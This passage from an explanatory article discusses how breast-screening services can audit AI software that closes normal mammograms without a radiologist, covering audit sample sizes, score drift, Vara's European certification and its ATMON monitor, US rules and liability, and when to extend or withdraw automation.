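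Measuring misses takes the least extra work during a silent trial, because experts are reading every case anyway. An average Norwegian breast centre screens about 15,400 women a year. If the software would close 60% of their examinations, a one-year silent trial provides about 9,300 cases it would have closed, each with two human readings. Once the software starts closing cases, every such reading is extra work for the experts.

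The trial can't show how experts will read the shorter, harder list that remains, which is one reason to increase the share of closed cases slowly. Starting with the lowest scores would be safer for patients, but closing a random tenth gives a fairer comparison, because the cases people still read have the same mix of scores as the closed ones.

### How many closed cases to audit

If the true miss rate is r, the chance of finding no misses in n randomly chosen closed cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. If the rate is 1 in 3,000 and a service audits 9,000 cases, that chance is 5%. If it finds no misses, it can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 3,000. The same formula gives the rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n when a sample of n cases has no misses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

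Good software can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 10,000, an audit of 9,000 cases still has a 59% chance of finding at least one miss. A larger audit can allow for a few:

| Misses allowed | Audited cases needed to rule out 1 in 3,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 41% |
| 1 | 14,200 | 58% |
| 2 | 18,900 | 71% |
| 3 | 23,300 | 79% |

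The service has to choose a row before it starts. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

An ongoing 5% audit would cover only about 460 examinations a year at the average Norwegian centre, so reaching 9,000 would take almost 20 years. For the whole country it would take about 15 months. Centres that use the same software version and threshold should therefore pool their audits, while checking that the total doesn't hide poor results at one site. In the United States, the American College of Radiology has a registry, Assess-AI, that helps practices monitor their imaging software.

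Reading 9,000 low-risk mammograms once takes about 98 hours at the 39 seconds per mammogram measured in PRAIM. Following up the recalls may take longer. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal. At that rate, radiologists would recall about 110 women in the audit and find roughly one cancer.

Auditing more cases near the threshold makes better use of this effort. In the earlier example of 50,000 closed examinations, 40,000 had a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and the 10,000 near the threshold had a risk of 8 in 10,000. A random audit of 9,000 would include about two cancers. An audit of 9,000 from the riskier group would include about seven, which is much better evidence on whether the threshold is too high.

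The gain is smaller if the service wants the miss rate for all closed cases. Reading 4,100 examinations from the safer group and 2,900 from the riskier one, then weighting each group by its true size, gives about the same precision as 9,000 random readings. The safer group still needs auditing, because a technical fault could give an obvious cancer a very low score, far from the threshold.

### Why the auditor's reading is not the truth

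Auditors miss cancers too, especially the ones that are also hard for the AI. Among the Norwegian examinations scored 1 to 5, radiologists had found only 15 of the 59 cancers. If auditors find no missed cancers in 9,000 readings, that rules out a rate of detectable cancers above 1 in 3,000. But if they detect only the same share as those radiologists, the rate of all cancers could still be as high as 1 in 750. The rate of detectable cancers is the right one for deciding whether closing cases makes patients worse off than human reading, though the rate of all cancers is closer to what a woman wants to know when she receives a normal result.

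Auditors may read a case less carefully if they know the AI closed it, or more carefully than usual if they know they are doing an audit. Mixing audit cases into the ordinary reading list without a label avoids both problems.

Later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that auditors miss, but they take years to arrive. A British evaluation listed in ISRCTN, a register of clinical studies, counts a case as positive if a biopsy confirms cancer within 39 months of screening. A case is negative only if the next screen, at least 31 months later, is also clear. A service that started closing cases in January 2027 would not have complete results for its first patients until the spring of 2030.

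Waiting for symptoms is also a different check from a biopsy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. If a scan missed a small clot that then dissolved on its own, the result would have counted as a correct negative.

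Cancer screening also has the opposite problem, because some cancers diagnosed later were not visible at the time. In the low-scoring Norwegian group, radiologists missed 44 cancers, so these would have appeared later even with human reading. If the AI had closed every examination in that group, the number could have risen to 59. Chance typically produces a difference of about ten between two groups of this size, so a registry might not clearly show the extra 15. A registry is more useful for detecting a serious failure than a small increase in misses.

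### Drift

A local threshold is reliable only while the AI's scores keep the same meaning. The AI's performance can change after it is introduced, which is called drift. The developer Vara lists new hardware, sites with different workflows and a changing population as causes of drift, and notes that several European programmes are extending the age range they screen.

In the British test of Google's mammography system, the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for new images. Software updates can also make recalibration necessary. Transpara 2.1 gives its top score to more cancers than version 1.7 did, so a service can't assume that a threshold set on the old version still carries the same risk.

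Suppose a Norwegian centre closes examinations scored 1 to 5, and a new scanner lowers every score by two points. The software then also closes examinations that would have scored 6 or 7. The share of examinations closed rises from 55% to 71%, and in a group the size of the Norwegian one, missed cancers that radiologists would have found rise from 15 to 21. At a centre that screens 300 women a week, the closed share normally varies by about three percentage points, so staff could notice the change within a week. A 5% audit might not detect the six extra cancers for years.

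A more dangerous kind of drift lowers the scores of examinations with cancer but not those of healthy ones. Fewer than one examination in a hundred has a cancer, so the share closed without a reader hardly changes. Only the audit and later diagnoses would reveal the problem. A service therefore needs these slower checks on missed disease as well as daily checks on scores, image quality and the share of examinations closed.

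It also needs limits that it can act on. If the usual rate of detectable misses is 2 in 10,000, a national 5% audit in Norway would find one or two a year. A limit of five misses would cause a false alarm in about one year in fifty, but if the miss rate tripled, the audit would reach that limit in fewer than half of all years. A lower limit would catch more failures and cause more false alarms. That may be acceptable, because temporarily returning to human reading does patients no harm if the service has enough readers.

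Returning new cases to human reading doesn't help the patients whose cases the AI has already closed, so the service should also re-read the cases closed since it last knew the system was working. For the average Norwegian centre, with the AI closing 60% of examinations, that means re-reading about 180 cases if staff find the fault within a week and 9,300 if they take a year.

### Vara's European certification

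On 2 September 2026, Vara, the Berlin company whose software the PRAIM study tested, announced the first European certification for AI that closes breast-screening cases on its own. According to Vara (2026), if the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it may report the result without a radiologist reading the images. At least one radiologist must read all remaining examinations. The approval is for organised screening and, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, does not cover women with symptoms.

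Certification permits the use but doesn't require it. National guidelines determine whether a programme may adopt it, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

Vara attributes the approval mainly to ATMON, a system that monitors the AI model. ATMON sets each site's threshold and tracks changes in mammography equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls. If these move outside set limits, it returns the site to full human reading. This would catch the new scanner in the example above, but the cancer detection rate is a weak signal of misses at a single site. An average Norwegian centre finds about 97 cancers a year. If the AI caused ten more misses a year, that number would fall by about as much as it often varies by chance.

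Vara's description of ATMON does not include re-reading a random sample of closed examinations. A programme that adopts the system should ask for this or arrange it itself, because no combination of the other signals measures the miss rate directly.

The main objection to the certification is that Vara's largest published study, PRAIM, did not test the certified use. Radiologists in PRAIM still read every examination and chose when to use the AI. The Next Web argues that screening programmes should keep this difference in mind, and MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study.

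The objection is correct about how radiologists used the software, but PRAIM provides good evidence on the most important risk. Closing the 107,164 control-group examinations tagged as normal would have missed the 25 cancers that radiologists found in them. By the audit table's standard, this result is just enough to rule out a miss rate above 1 in 3,000. The true rate may be lower, because the control group had a higher share of cancers than the AI group.

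PRAIM provides much less evidence on the rest of the workflow. Its simulation of closing cases used the decisions of two radiologists on the forwarded examinations, while the certification allows a single reader. A programme could close the normal cases and also remove the second reader from the others, but PRAIM tested neither change in practice. The study also came before ATMON's use in autonomous triage, so it can't show how often ATMON raises false alarms or how quickly it catches real faults. A country that adopts the certified mode could fill these gaps by introducing it in a random selection of centres first.

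Vara also presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web. Automatic monitoring can support human oversight, but a person still has to choose the limits, investigate alerts and make sure radiologists are available when the AI stops closing cases.

### US rules and responsibility for a miss

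American screening services cannot let AI close mammograms without a doctor reading them. *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, a patient handout from the American College of Radiology, states that the FDA has authorised no device to interpret radiology images without a doctor. This does not cover the autonomous eye-screening products, which are outside radiology.

For mammography, federal law is a further obstacle, because it requires a physician to interpret the images and sign the report. *H.R. 8526* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April and referred to committee, would allow an AI system to interpret the images and would remove the signature requirement. Even if the bill became law, the software would still need FDA authorisation.

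The FDA has shown little sign of relaxing its reviews. On 1 April 2026 it refused a request from Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology AI from premarket review under certain conditions. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists could easily notice if a product's performance changed. The FDA replied that a patient's true condition may not be known before the software causes a misdiagnosis, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. This concern is stronger for closed cases, where no radiologist sees the image. The FDA suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, in which it approves certain software changes in advance.

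Newer products in the United States are moving towards drafting reports rather than closing cases. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two systems that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports for a radiologist to review. In November, Harrison.ai announced that its own drafting software had also received breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

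As long as a radiologist reviews every case, responsibility is fairly clear. *Defining Role* (Zimmer, 2025) states that the US radiologist treating the patient is legally responsible for acting on the software's mistakes. When the software closes a case, there is no such radiologist. A missed finding could be due to a defect in the model, a threshold that was too high, or a hospital that ignored a warning, and each cause suggests that a different party is responsible. When the manufacturer's own system sets the threshold, as ATMON does, the manufacturer has a larger part in the decision.

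A contract should settle these questions before the software closes its first case, although it can't remove a patient's legal rights. For every closed case, the service should also record the score, the software version, the threshold and who approved it. Having a radiologist sign the reports without reading the images would be a poor solution, because the radiologist would be responsible for mistakes they had no chance to prevent.

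### When to extend automation and when to step back

Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, reports on a debate at the RSNA's 2025 meeting. The Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong set conditions for AI to read chest X-rays on its own, including zero hallucination, consistent results across all findings and a clear legal framework. Another radiologist compared AI to the machines that count blood cells, whose results pathologists don't verify one by one.

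A requirement of no errors is too strict, because human readers don't meet it either. The comparison with automated blood tests is more useful, but laboratories trust blood analyzers partly because they regularly check them with samples of known values. The random audit is a similar check for AI, except that the true answer is harder to establish.

A service can extend partial automation by raising the threshold one step at a time, as long as the audits show that reading the next group of cases is not worth the experts' time. Full automation needs other evidence as well, because the AI also decides whom to recall. Its false alarms are easy to measure, since every recalled patient has further tests, but it is harder to show that the AI finds as many cancers as the experts it would replace.

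The two strategies in AITIC gave different results for 78 of 252 cancers. If AI alone differs from the existing workflow equally often, and the two are equally sensitive, a silent trial needs about 770 cancers to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than five percentage points in sensitivity. At the Norwegian detection rate, that is roughly 120,000 examinations, which would take eight years at an average centre but only six months across the country. A single hospital therefore can't establish the case for full automation from its own data, but it can use them to check that results from a larger trial apply locally.

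A service should return to an earlier stage after some changes, even if nobody has found a missed cancer. After a new scanner or a major software update, it should run another silent period, at least on a sample of cases. If the service can't complete its audits, it should close fewer cases, because it no longer knows how many cancers it is missing.

Returning work to radiologists is easier under partial automation. If the average Norwegian centre had to resume reading the cases that AI closes, two radiologists would need about four hours a week between them. Under full automation, they would have to take over every examination without recent practice.

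Withdrawal can also come at short notice. At the European Congress of Radiology in 2026, the radiologist Susan Shelmerdine described a department that lost an AI tool after two years of use. Staff had one week's notice, DI Europe's *Ethical AI* reports, and the department depended on the tool more than anyone had realised, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*. Shelmerdine called for adequate notice, a gradual reduction in use and steps to maintain skills. A hospital can write a notice period into its contract and practise working without the tool, for example by turning off case closing for one week each year and measuring whether its readers can keep up.
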